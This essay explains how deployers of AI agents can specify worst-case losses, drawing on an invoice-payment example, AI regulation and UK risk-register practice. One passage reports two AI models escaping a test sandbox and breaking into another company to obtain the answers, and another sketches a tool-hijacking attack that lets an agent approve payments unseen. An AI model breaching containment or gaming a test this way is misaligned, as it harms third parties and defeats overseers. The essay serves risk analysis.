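# How deployers of AI agents should specify worst cases

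## What a worst-case question asks of someone deploying an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending payments or changing files, with little or no human approval of each step. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent and decides what it is allowed to access. It is often a different company from the developer, which built the underlying model. Before an agent goes live, someone at the deployer, such as a finance director, an insurance broker or a member of the risk committee, will often ask what the worst realistic outcome is. The usual answer is a single scenario, described in a sentence or two. Most problems arise because people then use that scenario to settle several quite different decisions.

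There is no settled definition of an agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance for businesses from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), usefully distinguishes action-space from autonomy. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how far the agent can set its own steps toward a goal. IMDA treats action-space as affecting how bad a failure would be, and autonomy as affecting how likely one is. A deployer who bought the model from somebody else can't retrain it but does control its permissions, and so has considerable influence over the size of the possible loss.

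### The invoice agent and the decisions that hang on its worst case

Suppose a company uses an agent, the invoice agent, to pay its suppliers. The agent makes 2,000 payments a month, averaging $6,000 each and capped at $20,000. The money comes from an account that holds at most $5 million. About $12 million passes through the account each month, so the company has to refill it at least twice. The manager responsible for the agent has written down a single worst case, "one false $20,000 invoice is paid".

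This answer makes some sense, since no single payment can exceed the cap if the cap works. But 250 payments at the cap would empty a full account, so the named worst case is 1/250 of what the account can hold. Whether that matters depends on what the company wants to use the worst case for.

A company deciding whether to deploy an agent at all has to compare what the agent saves with what it will lose on average over a year or so, and also ask whether it could cause a loss the company would not survive. To set the agent's permissions, the company needs to know the reachable loss, which is the most the agent could lose or damage with the access it holds, however unlikely that is. A response plan depends less on the size of the loss than on the kind of event and how fast it happens. The company needs to know, for example, who can freeze the account on a Saturday night and whether the bank can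 still recall the money. To choose an insurance limit, it needs the chance that a loss exceeds the limit and some idea of by how much.

One false $20,000 invoice is a poor guide to all of these. In an insurance scenario, the loss may well fall below the policy's deductible.

### Losses, tails and cut-offs

All four decisions draw on a loss distribution, which lists the possible losses over a stated period and the probability of each. Here is one for a year of the invoice agent. The figures are made up and much too coarse, but they are enough to do the arithmetic.

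| Loss in the year | Chance of this loss | Chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80% | 20% |
| $20,000 | 17% | 3% |
| $200,000 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| $5,000,000 | 0.2% | 0% |

The right-hand column gives the exceedance probability, the chance that a loss is larger than a stated amount within a stated period. The chance of a loss larger than $20,000 within one year is 3%. Both the amount and the period are necessary, because "a 3% chance of a big loss" could describe very different risks.

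The tail is the set of rare, large losses at the far end, here the bottom two rows. To get the expected loss, multiply each loss by its chance and add up the results: $3,400 from the second row, $5,600 from the third and $10,000 from the last, or $19,000 a year. About 82% of that comes from losses larger than the owner's worst case, though such losses turn up in only 3 years out of 100. A tail in which very large losses make up much of the expected loss is a heavy tail. The numbers here produce one because they were chosen to; whether real agents have heavy tails is an empirical matter. (Even the 0% in the corner is too neat. The company keeps refilling the account, so a fault that nobody notices could take more than $5 million.)

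Compared with this table, the owner's scenario is a single incomplete point because it has an amount but no probability.

Nobody can describe every possible outcome, so any written assessment has to stop somewhere. How it stops matters a lot, and statisticians distinguish censoring from truncation. Censoring leaves out the detail past a cut-off but still records that outcomes lie beyond it, and how often. Truncation drops those outcomes entirely. If a clinic's scales only go up to 150 kilograms, a nurse who writes "over 150" for a heavier patient is censoring. A nurse who throws the slip away is truncating, and anyone who later reads those records would conclude that the clinic had no patients above 150 kilograms.

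The owner of the invoice agent has truncated the table by dropping the bottom two rows and scaling up the remaining chances to total 100%. This reduces the calculated expected loss from $19,000 a year to about $3,500. A censored version would add that there is roughly a 3% chance a year of a loss above $20,000, and that the company has not worked out what such a loss would look like. By counting every larger loss as $20,000, a reader could calculate that the expected loss must be more than $4,000, but could not recover the missing $15,000 or so. Still, the insurance buyer and whoever sets the permissions would know to ask about the larger losses.

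There are decent reasons for having a cut-off. Staff can't rehearse for everything, and a scenario in which the company ceases to exist gives them little to practise. British government planners deliberately leave highly unlikely extremes out of what they call the reasonable worst-case scenario. A cut-off does harm when the document doesn't mention it and people who later rely on the document assume that nothing worse than what it describes can happen.

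### Three ways a scenario cuts off the tail

A worst-case scenario can describe the right kind of event but underestimate its size. The invoice agent's worst case assumes that the cap holds, but the cap is a software setting. If someone mistypes it or an update resets it, a single false payment could be as large as the account balance.

A scenario can also describe the wrong kind of event. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote, describes a hypothetical case similar to the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then approve payments and alter contracts without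 setting off an alert. The payments are capped, but an altered contract can commit the company to far more than $20,000. A worst case written in terms of invoices omits that loss, as well as leaked bank details and a fault that stops payments until suppliers stop delivering.

An AI agent may harm someone other than its deployer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers. An evaluator who had listed only the ways a model might fail the test would have missed this possibility.

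Another mistake is to write a scenario that allows only one event at a time. Nothing about the agent justifies limiting the worst case to "one false invoice", since whatever got the first one through will probably get the second through as well. At roughly 100 payments per working day, an attacker who controlled every payment could send 250 of them at the cap in two and a half days. In the agencies' procurement case, the attacker acts under the agent's own trusted identity, so the audit logs look normal and detection comes late. Mistakes can also accumulate without an attacker. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer interviewed by TechTarget, described agents that make one wrong decision and then act on it repeatedly. A list of single events, however long, also leaves out what engineers call common-cause failures, in which one fault makes many agents or safeguards fail together.

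Distinguishing these problems is useful because people tend to respond to criticism of a worst case by raising the number. Raising it from $20,000 to $100,000 helps with the first problem, but it doesn't address the contract and covers only the first five of the 250 payments.

### What the EU AI Act makes deployers write down

The European Union's AI Act, the obvious place to look for a legal duty, defines risk as how probable a harm is combined with how severe it would be (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, from deployers, who use a system under their authority. A company that builds its own agent and uses it can be both.

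Article 9, on risk management for high-risk AI systems, in effect requires providers to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate those risks under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce the remaining risk to a level they judge acceptable. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. The article covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Their initial list can omit risks that nobody could reasonably foresee, but they must also evaluate further risks that show up in data from systems already in use.

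Articles 26 and 27 of the EU AI Act apply to deployers. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it and report if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk. Article 26 does not require them to write down a possible loss.

Article 27 comes closer, because it requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, who it is likely to affect, "the specific risks of harm likely to have an impact" on those people, the human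 oversight, and what they will do if the risks materialise.

The word "likely" in Article 27 excludes many risks. A deployer only has to decide which risks are likely and describe those, whereas providers have to work with probabilities under Article 9. The deployer must also take into account the information the provider supplied, so it may never learn of a risk that the provider left out as unforeseeable. A deployer can also take on Article 9 duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system or using an ordinary one for a high-risk purpose.

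None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. The regulation moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which Article 27 covers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the official text from the Council of the EU (2026).

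Even then, these requirements would almost certainly not apply to the invoice agent. Paying commercial suppliers is not one of the listed high-risk uses, and Articles 9 and 27 cover harms to people's health, safety and rights. These articles therefore don't require a company to document the risk that an agent will lose the company's own money.

### What the voluntary guidance adds

Outside the EU the relevant texts are voluntary, and some of them fit an agent like this one much better. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records that the digital minister announced the first version of Singapore's framework at Davos in January 2026. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework addresses deployers directly, whether they build agents or buy them. It says they should assess risk by likelihood and impact, and lists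 factors for each, such as task complexity for likelihood, and access to sensitive data and the reversibility of actions for impact. It gives financial transactions as an example of a use where errors do more damage, and includes payments among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval.

IMDA then tells organisations to decide whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after their safeguards, is tolerable. It adds that "there will always be a level of risk remaining". This is about halfway to censoring. The deployer acknowledges that something lies beyond the assessment, but doesn't have to say how likely or how large it is.

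CISA (2026), the American agency among the six behind the guidance, released it on 1 May. The chapter on designing agents is mainly for developers, while the chapters on deploying and operating them are for vendors and operators. Operators should "perform realistic threat modelling", which means working out in advance how an attacker might get in and what they could then do. The agencies also tell organisations to "anticipate what could go wrong" and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying out $12 million a month does not seem to meet that last condition. A deployer who took the guidance literally would either have no invoice agent or make a person approve its payments.

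In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still collecting views. Its request for information in the Federal Register (2026) noted that some organisations already protect their agents with ordinary security practices such as least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs. NIST (2026) announced that replies from deployers and developers would inform voluntary guidelines, and its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), set out that February, also planned future guidelines. The agency had earlier proposed sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025).

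Among the most common requests in the replies covered by Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) was a version of NIST's framework written specifically for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft objected that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while acting within its authorisation. Under such definitions, a company could pay false invoices for months without recording an incident. A filing from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. The invoice agent is not critical infrastructure, but if it made 2,000 payments a month, it would get two wrong every month at 99.9% and one wrong about every four years at 99.999%. Not every wrong payment is a false invoice, let alone one at the cap, but at 99.9% something resembling the owner's worst case could be fairly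 routine.

PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes a 67-page profile for managing the risks of agents, written by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and based on the view that methods centred on the model alone are not enough. The profile supplements NIST's general AI risk framework, according to Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk*, a vendor's guide and so not the strongest authority. The guide also highlights the NIST framework's requirement that organisations document the risks they cannot measure, which bears directly on cut-offs. A deployer who did this would have at least a rough form of censoring, because its records would show where losses had gone unmeasured.

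### Where the single worst case comes from

The risk-assessment provisions of the AI Act, Singapore's framework and the six-agency guidance do not explicitly tell a deployer to name a single worst realistic scenario. The practice seems to come from the format of risk-assessment forms. If risk is likelihood combined with impact, a form for recording it will usually have a box for each, and the impact box holds one entry. Since one entry can't hold a distribution of losses, the person filling in the form has to pick one loss to represent them all, and asking "how bad could it be?" is the natural way to pick.

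In one of the Singapore framework's case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation software, replaced its internal IT help desk with an agent. Beforehand, it scored every type of ticket on three questions. The first was "If the agent gets this wrong, how bad is it?", and the others were whether the action could be undone and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, were rated low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles those without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

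This is much better than a bare worst case. Asking about reversibility and oversight covers factors that a single severity score would miss, and keeping the agent away from the most dangerous tickets directly limits the possible loss. But "this" refers to one ticket. A wrongly granted access request is reversible in that an engineer can revoke the access, but revoking it doesn't undo any copying an intruder did in the meantime. Because the audit covers only a sample every two weeks, there could be many such grants before anyone looks. The manager of the invoice agent answered the same question about a single payment, for which $20,000 is correct.

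## How governments define a reasonable worst case

British officials have specified worst cases for national risks since the early 2000s, and they have written rules for doing so. The government keeps an internal list of the most serious risks, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes an external version for businesses, charities and emergency planners. The current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026), came out on 14 July. Each risk has a reasonable worst-case scenario, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

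Roger Hargreaves, who led the Cabinet Office team in charge of the method, told a parliamentary committee that governments around the world regarded it as a gold standard, according to a speaker in a House of Lords (2023) debate. But the definition only works if someone can tell a plausible outcome from a highly unlikely extreme, so it matters a lot who decides and by what rules.

### How a department writes a scenario

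*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the report of the House of Lords committee that heard Hargreaves, describes the procedure as it then stood. A government department first looks for things that could go wrong in its policy area. It takes responsibility for each risk it identifies, including preparing for it, and writes a scenario after consulting its chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies and people in the relevant industry. Independent experts then review the scenario. Next, the department records in a template how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do, and scientific advisers, senior officials and ministers check and sign off the result.

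In older instructions, since published by the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government told departments to write a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on evidence such as intelligence, data or historical precedent. The House of Lords committee called the result a "subjective judgement", somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one.

That leaves an owner many scenarios to choose from. In the made-up loss table for the invoice agent, the most likely outcome is no loss and the worst is a loss of $5 million. The owner could truthfully report a 20% chance per year of losing at least $20,000, a 3% chance of losing at least $200,000, or a 0.2% chance of losing $5 million. Choosing a scenario therefore sets both the likelihood and the impact, so two careful people could put the same risk in quite different places on a chart.

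Departments also have an incentive to write mild scenarios, which give them less to prepare for, and in 2021 the Cabinet Office team had no power to formally audit their preparations. The expert reviewers are probably the main protection against this. In 2026 they come from industry, local bodies, charities and universities as well as from government, and the UK government says this mix is partly meant to avoid groupthink. A company that lets an agent's manager write the worst case without expert review lacks this protection.

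### Scores in the 2026 register

Departments score both likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. For most risks, likelihood means the chance of the risk occurring within the next five years. For malicious risks such as cyber attacks, it means the chance within two years, because those threats change faster. The different periods make the likelihood scores harder to compare, so the table converts them into yearly chances, assuming a constant chance each year.

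| Likelihood score | Chance within the horizon | Yearly chance, five-year horizon | Yearly chance, two-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |

At the bottom of band 4, a cyber attack is about two and a half times as likely in any one year as a flood. Band 1 has no lower limit, so it can include both a once-in-3,000-years event and a once-in-100,000-years event.

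The impact score covers seven kinds of harm: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. Sir John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that the old practice of averaging scores across different harms was not meaningful. The UK government now describes the score as "driven by the most severe consequences". This is an improvement if departments apply it literally, because an average can hide one catastrophic effect among several mild ones.

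The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. One of the most serious is "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has yet identified. Its impact is rated catastrophic and its likelihood 5–25%. The scenario assumes that half the population falls ill. The UK government adds that the true share could be higher or lower, but doesn't say how likely a worse outcome is.

Scores can also change a lot even when the hazard itself hasn't. In this edition, officials raised the impact of a water supply failure to catastrophic, mainly because further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than they had expected. Plans based on the previous score therefore prepared for too small an event.

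The register treats AI as a chronic risk, one that causes damage gradually over many years. The government assesses chronic risks separately, using a different method. Departments must still show how AI affects the sudden emergencies on the register, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

### What the older rules leave out

The guide to the 2026 register does not give a number for "highly unlikely". The older UK government instructions set a threshold for including a risk on the internal list. Officials may have changed it since, but it is the most precise statement of how unlikely a risk must be for the British method to exclude it.

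In general, a department needed evidence that the event had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For attacks, it could instead show that someone had the intent and the capability, and that the country was vulnerable. The threshold also appears in the document as 0.00001%, which should be 0.001%, so anyone who copied the percentage would set the threshold a hundred times too low.

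This rule excludes the least likely events, however large their losses. But the floor is very low. The $5 million loss in the invoice agent's table has a yearly chance of 0.2%, which is 200 times the floor, so a company that adopted the British rule would still have to consider that loss. The floor can't justify a worst case of $20,000. Only the much looser judgement about what is "plausible" could do that, and the rules don't quantify it.

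Excluded risks can also add up. A thousand independent risks, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000, would all fall below the threshold, yet the chance that at least one happens is about 0.5% a year.

Officials could also leave out a risk because there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". This rule removes risks whose likelihood nobody knows, including some that may be fairly common, rather than risks below a set likelihood. It seems a bad rule to copy for AI agents, since a company that deployed its first agent last month has almost no record of its own to assess.

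Another rule discouraged scenarios with very similar consequences, so officials could drop the less likely of two risks that would do much the same damage. This also removes the dropped risk's probability from the assessment. Suppose the 0.2% chance of an emptied account comes from a 0.1% chance of stolen credentials, a 0.06% chance of a mistyped cap and a 0.04% chance of a software fault. A company that kept only the stolen-credentials scenario, with its own probability, would record a 0.1% chance of losing $5 million instead of 0.2%. It could avoid this by writing one general scenario for an emptied account and adding up the probabilities of its causes. The instructions encouraged general scenarios, but mainly to keep the list manageable.

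Finally, departments scored only single events. They noted two kinds of connection between risks but did not score the combinations. Linked risks share a cause or trigger each other, as when a storm leads to flooding. Compound risks have separate causes but make each other worse, as when heavy snow arrives during a fuel shortage. The scores therefore omit the part of the tail where several moderate losses arrive together, which includes many common-cause failures. They still cover knock-on effects within a single scenario. For instance, a national power cut in the 2026 register includes the rapid failure of water, sewage and communications.

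Officials placed the excluded risks "under review" for later consideration, so people inside government had something close to a censored record. Readers who have only the published register can't see which risks were excluded or why, so for them the record is closer to a truncated one.

No threshold helps with a risk that nobody proposes. The 2008 and 2010 registers did not include volcanoes. In April 2010 an eruption in Iceland closed 300 airports in 12 countries for about a week and cost airlines $1.7 billion. Beddington, then chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that nobody had thought about the risk from Icelandic volcanoes, even though eruptions there are frequent.

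### Why a government would want a cut-off

The main argument for the method is that it makes risks comparable. If one department described a typical flood and another described the worst imaginable cyber attack, the comparison would reflect how cautious each department was more than how serious the risks were. The older UK government instructions required a reasonable worst case for every risk for this reason. The UK government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) reports that a review of the method in 2021 and 2022, with input from the Royal Academy of Engineering, also counted the single consistent approach as a strength.

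Comparability is only a limited defence of reasonable worst cases, because scenarios in the same form can differ in severity. "Worst plausible" doesn't set a probability, so one department might choose an event with a 10% chance and another an event with a 0.1% chance, and both could call the result reasonable. The scenarios would be comparable if every department used the same probability, for example by describing the loss it expected to exceed once in a hundred years. For many malicious risks, though, nobody could estimate that loss with much confidence.

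The argument that planning should be proportionate is stronger. Money that a department spends on an almost impossible event isn't available for likely ones, and the UK government defends the reasonable worst case as a way to make preparations "both proportionate and effective". This is a good reason to limit which outcomes a department plans for, but it doesn't justify leaving worse outcomes out of the record, since a line describing them takes almost no effort to write.

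A cut-off also limits speculation, because without one, people who fear blame for missing something will keep adding to the list. David Blagden, an academic who gave evidence to the House of Lords committee, suggested that this was already happening, and Lord Ricketts doubted that the 38 risks in the 2020 register were much of a guide to spending. The 2026 register has two and a half times as many entries. With an evidence requirement, anyone who proposes a risk must at least produce something that others can check.

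The British method partly covers the risks it omits by planning for consequences that its scenarios share. Officials identify these consequences, such as loss of power or large numbers of casualties, and set planning assumptions for how large they could be. Emergency services can then build general capabilities that work whatever the cause. A deployer can do the same. For example, a quick way to freeze the invoice agent's account is useful whether a thief or a software update caused the problem. But officials derive the assumptions from the listed scenarios, so if all of those are too mild, the general capabilities will probably be too small as well.

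### What the Lords criticised in 2021

The House of Lords committee accepted that the government needed a central risk assessment but thought people placed far too much confidence in the existing one. It found that the assessment was biased against unlikely risks with very large impacts. At the time, officials assessed every risk over two years, and Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." A risk that looks negligible over two years can still be likely enough over several decades to justify spending money now.

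The committee also doubted the likelihood scores, because the uncertainty could span at least a factor of ten for risks without good statistics, especially malicious ones. The chart of likelihood against impact could therefore "lead to a false sense of confidence". The 2026 bands still have this problem. Each middle band covers a factor of five, so a tenfold uncertainty would spread a risk over two or three of them, but the chart shows the risk in one position.

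Three current or former chief scientific advisers, Beddington, Vallance and Sir Mark Walport, suggested using several scenarios for a risk. Beddington pointed to the "enormous variation" between the most probable case, the reasonable worst case and the very worst case. A single scenario doesn't show that variation, even if the department has chosen it well.

Witnesses were just as worried about connections between risks. Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher, reported that 40% of the electricity system failures his team tested led to failures in other infrastructure. In work for the Environment Agency, his team found that 15% of homes were at risk of flooding but 60% depended on infrastructure that was itself at risk. A planner who counted only the 15% would miss most of the people a flood could affect.

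The committee recommended using several scenarios wherever a risk could take different forms, including some scenarios in which one failure leads to others. It recommended a five-year horizon, with additional assessments looking 15 years ahead for chronic, unlikely or especially serious risks. It also wanted a second chart of impact against vulnerability, which is often easier to judge than likelihood. For example, the invoice agent's owner may not know how often attackers will try to hijack it, but can easily check whether anyone would notice 250 payments at the cap.

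The UK government agreed with much of this in its March 2022 reply. It promised to use several scenarios for a risk where doing so would reduce uncertainty and where the impacts and the response would differ between them. It accepted horizons of up to five years but kept two years for malicious risks because it considered the uncertainty beyond that unacceptable. It also moved chronic risks to a separate method, planned exercises on cascading emergencies and promised to consider the vulnerability approach. In answering this recommendation, it did not take up the 15-year assessments.

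The 2026 register follows the reply on horizons. It also has separate entries for tidal, river and surface water flooding, which will help planners because each kind needs a different response. But listing different kinds of flood separately does little to address Beddington's point about the range of severity within one risk.

### Several emergencies at once

In November 2026 a different committee's report, the House of Lords' *Are we ready?* (2026), returned to the problem of combined crises. It called current resilience plans "largely out of date" because they deal with one crisis, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, and not with several that happen together or trigger each other. The report criticised the plans more than the scoring method, but officials and local planners build plans from the risk assessment. If the assessment scores events one at a time, the plans are likely to deal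 with single events too.

The committee's examples show how separate problems can share a cause. Nine retailers account for about 94.5% of the food sold through British supermarkets, and the country imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China. A failure at one of these points could cause problems in many places at once. A company that runs a dozen agents on one developer's model depends on that model in a similar way, and a separate worst case for each agent would not show this shared dependence.

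The 2026 register includes eight linked scenarios, but the guide does not explain "linked", so it is unclear how far they cover combinations of risks. If the term still means what it did in the older instructions, officials have begun to include combinations that they used to leave unscored. The eight could also be variants of a single risk. The UK government does ask infrastructure operators to consider how their own plans would cope if, for example, power and water failed at the same time.

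A reasonable worst-case scenario can combine several events. The UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, uses reasonable worst-case scenarios in its first published risk assessment and includes combined events as one of seven themes. A deployer could likewise write a scenario in which an attacker controls the invoice agent on a weekend when the only person who can freeze the account is unreachable.

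### Registers built differently

Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, told the House of Lords committee that Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of a classification he devised. It uses nine indicators to sort risks into six classes according to how they should be managed. Besides damage and probability, the indicators include how uncertain the estimates are, how long the damage lasts, whether it is reversible and how long it takes to appear.

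The classes, which have names from Greek mythology, differ from the older British rules in how they treat ignorance. "Damocles" risks, such as that of a large chemical plant, have a high impact and a low probability. "Pythia" risks, such as those from human interventions in ecosystems, are highly uncertain in both likelihood and extent of damage. A British official could have excluded a Pythia risk for lack of evidence, whereas Renn's system lists it and gives it a management strategy, even though the size of the possible loss remains unknown. The committee recommended grouping British risks this way, and the UK government promised to give the classes due consideration.

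*Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) presents a more quantitative method, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Department of Homeland Security and applied to 28 threats and hazards. For deaths, injuries and economic damage, analysts estimate both the average per year and the greatest amount in a single episode. They give a low, a best and a high estimate of each, so an American summary sheet has six figures for each of these harms, whereas a British department describes one scenario.

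Reporting both the average and the extreme loss gives readers a rough idea of how heavy the tail is. The invoice agent's expected loss is $19,000 a year, and the greatest single loss in its table is $5 million, over 260 times as much. Readers who saw both figures would know that a bad year could be far worse than the average. The range around the larger figure could also show that the company isn't sure whether someone would stop the payments before the account was empty or only after it had been refilled.

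Willis and colleagues still leave out the absolute worst case. They define the greatest episode as a reasonable worst case that planners could use, but they estimate it from a range of possible events rather than a single scenario. Analysts also record how often the threat occurs, how predictable it is and how precise the estimates are. The method doesn't require a separate probability for the greatest episode, so it doesn't provide a full set of exceedance probabilities, and an insurance buyer would still have to ask how likely the $5 million loss was.

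The RAND team designed the method partly to deal with disagreement. People may rank risks differently because they define them differently, have the facts wrong or care about different harms. A common description should reduce the first two kinds of disagreement and leave decision-makers to argue about which harms matter most. Earlier evaluations of the ranking method the team drew on found that it could do this, but they did not test whether the estimates of extreme losses were accurate.

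The figures can look more reliable than they are. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that the summary sheets involve "considerable subjective input", and that gaps in the data remained even after they asked the department for help. Their screening rules also removed threats for which the department had no major responsibility, so the list was incomplete. Asking for low, best and high estimates doesn't improve an analyst's judgement, but a wide range shows readers how little the analyst knows, which a single scenario can't do.

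## What two pandemics showed about the British scenario

Two pandemics have tested Britain's reasonable worst-case scenario, and it failed differently each time. Swine flu in 2009 killed far fewer people than the published worst case, which many people had taken for a forecast. Covid-19 also killed fewer people than the official pandemic scenario assumed, but Britain was badly prepared for it. Officials had planned for a different disease, and had thought more about coping with deaths than about preventing them.

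### Swine flu and the 65,000 deaths

Swine flu (H1N1) reached Britain in April 2009, before anyone knew how dangerous it was. Officials published planning assumptions with a worst case of 65,000 deaths. Dame Deirdre Hine's review of the response for the four UK health ministers, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), reports 457 known deaths by 18 March 2010, about 1/140 of the worst case.

A sound worst case should exceed the actual outcome nearly every time, so a single mild pandemic is weak evidence that 65,000 was a bad one. To judge the figure, a reader would need to know how likely officials thought it was.

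The clearer failure was that people came to think the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. England's chief medical officer had carefully explained to journalists that the number was for planning, and some reported it that way. Officials then had to revise the figure down sharply. Hine's interviewees generally agreed that the term was unhelpful because it suggested something reasonably likely.

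Some interviewees also objected to how officials built the scenario. The officials had combined pessimistic values for every parameter, which these interviewees thought made the result too unlikely to be appropriate for planning. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the share of people who fall ill reaches its worst-case value, and the same chance for the share of patients who die. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100, and adding a third independent parameter with the same odds lowers it to 1 in 1,000.

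But if the parameters tend to be bad together, the combination can be nearly as likely as any one of them. For the invoice agent, a false invoice, a broken payment cap and a weekend without alerts are very unlikely to coincide by accident, but a single attacker with administrator access could cause all three. The person writing the scenario therefore has to check whether the worst cases share a cause to judge whether it is reasonable to combine them.

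The worst case also affected how the government responded. Hine noted a tendency in emergencies to assume the worst case when information is missing, and to commit resources to match. The alternative is to plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. She didn't say which approach was better, but wanted ministers to choose between them deliberately.

The national pandemic plan covered a range of outcomes, up to half the population falling ill and 2.5% of those people dying, but several contributors told Hine that it was hard to switch from a plan built around a worse pandemic to a more proportionate response. Health workers kept testing suspected cases, tracing contacts and handing out preventive drugs for longer than some experts thought useful. One vaccine manufacturer also refused to include a break clause in its contract, which made it harder to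 cut the order. Hine still judged the response as a whole "proportionate and effective".

By the second wave, the government had better information to publish than the worst case. Early on, modellers couldn't estimate the death rate because many infected people had no symptoms and nobody had counted them. By the end of the first wave, they had enough data to forecast the second very accurately. The government never used those forecasts publicly because it was still concentrating on planning assumptions. A deployer could easily do the same by keeping an agent's pre-launch worst case in the risk register after collecting a year of payment records.

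Scientists and ministers discussed the caveats at the time, but Hine found that nobody seemed to have argued persuasively for alternative scenarios. She recommended that a working group review how officials calculated planning scenarios and used them in public. She also recommended that health departments reconsider the term "reasonable worst case", which is still in the national register sixteen years later.

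### The two disease scenarios before Covid-19

The national plan's own worst case was 750,000 deaths (2.5% of 30 million patients), much larger than 65,000. According to the 2014 risk assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published in part, combining the figures "can be misleading" and such high rates of both illness and death are "relatively unlikely". Officials evidently understood the objection that Hine reported, but they kept the 750,000 figure.

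*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, compares this scenario with the only other one the government had for a human infectious disease. That one covered a newly emerging disease other than influenza.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | New infectious disease: deaths | New infectious disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
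| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019, the influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the scenario for other new diseases, and no scenario covered the range between them, where Covid-19's death toll later fell. A planner using this table would have concluded that a pandemic means influenza and that any other new disease will be a small outbreak.

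The second scenario was based on data from SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003 without becoming a pandemic. In 2013 an expert committee had advised the health department that a new infectious disease was "likely", but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further, which was in effect a censored answer. The department replaced that answer with a specific small outbreak, and Hallett calls the decision to rely on SARS alone a significant error. Anyone who saw only the scenario's figure of 200 deaths could not tell that the experts had declined to give a number.

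The two scenarios also differed in how they accounted for the government's response. The influenza figures left out any effect of countermeasures, because officials thought it too hard to predict. The 2019 scenario for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Comparing their figures is therefore like comparing the $5 million that the invoice agent could lose if nobody stops it with the $20,000 it loses if the cap works.

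The briefing Matt Hancock received when he became health secretary in July 2018 also paired mismatched figures. It put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and the impact at 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. But 3% is the chance of any influenza pandemic, including a mild one. Multiplying the two figures gives 22,500 deaths a year, which is far too high if most pandemics are milder than the worst case. The same mistake with the invoice agent would be to multiply the 20% chance of any loss by the $5 million maximum, which gives an expected loss of $1 million a year instead of the correct figure of $19,000 in the table.

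### Why a larger number would not have helped

More than 200,000 death certificates in the UK have mentioned Covid-19. That is well under a third of the deaths the influenza scenario assumed, so officials had not underestimated how many people could die.

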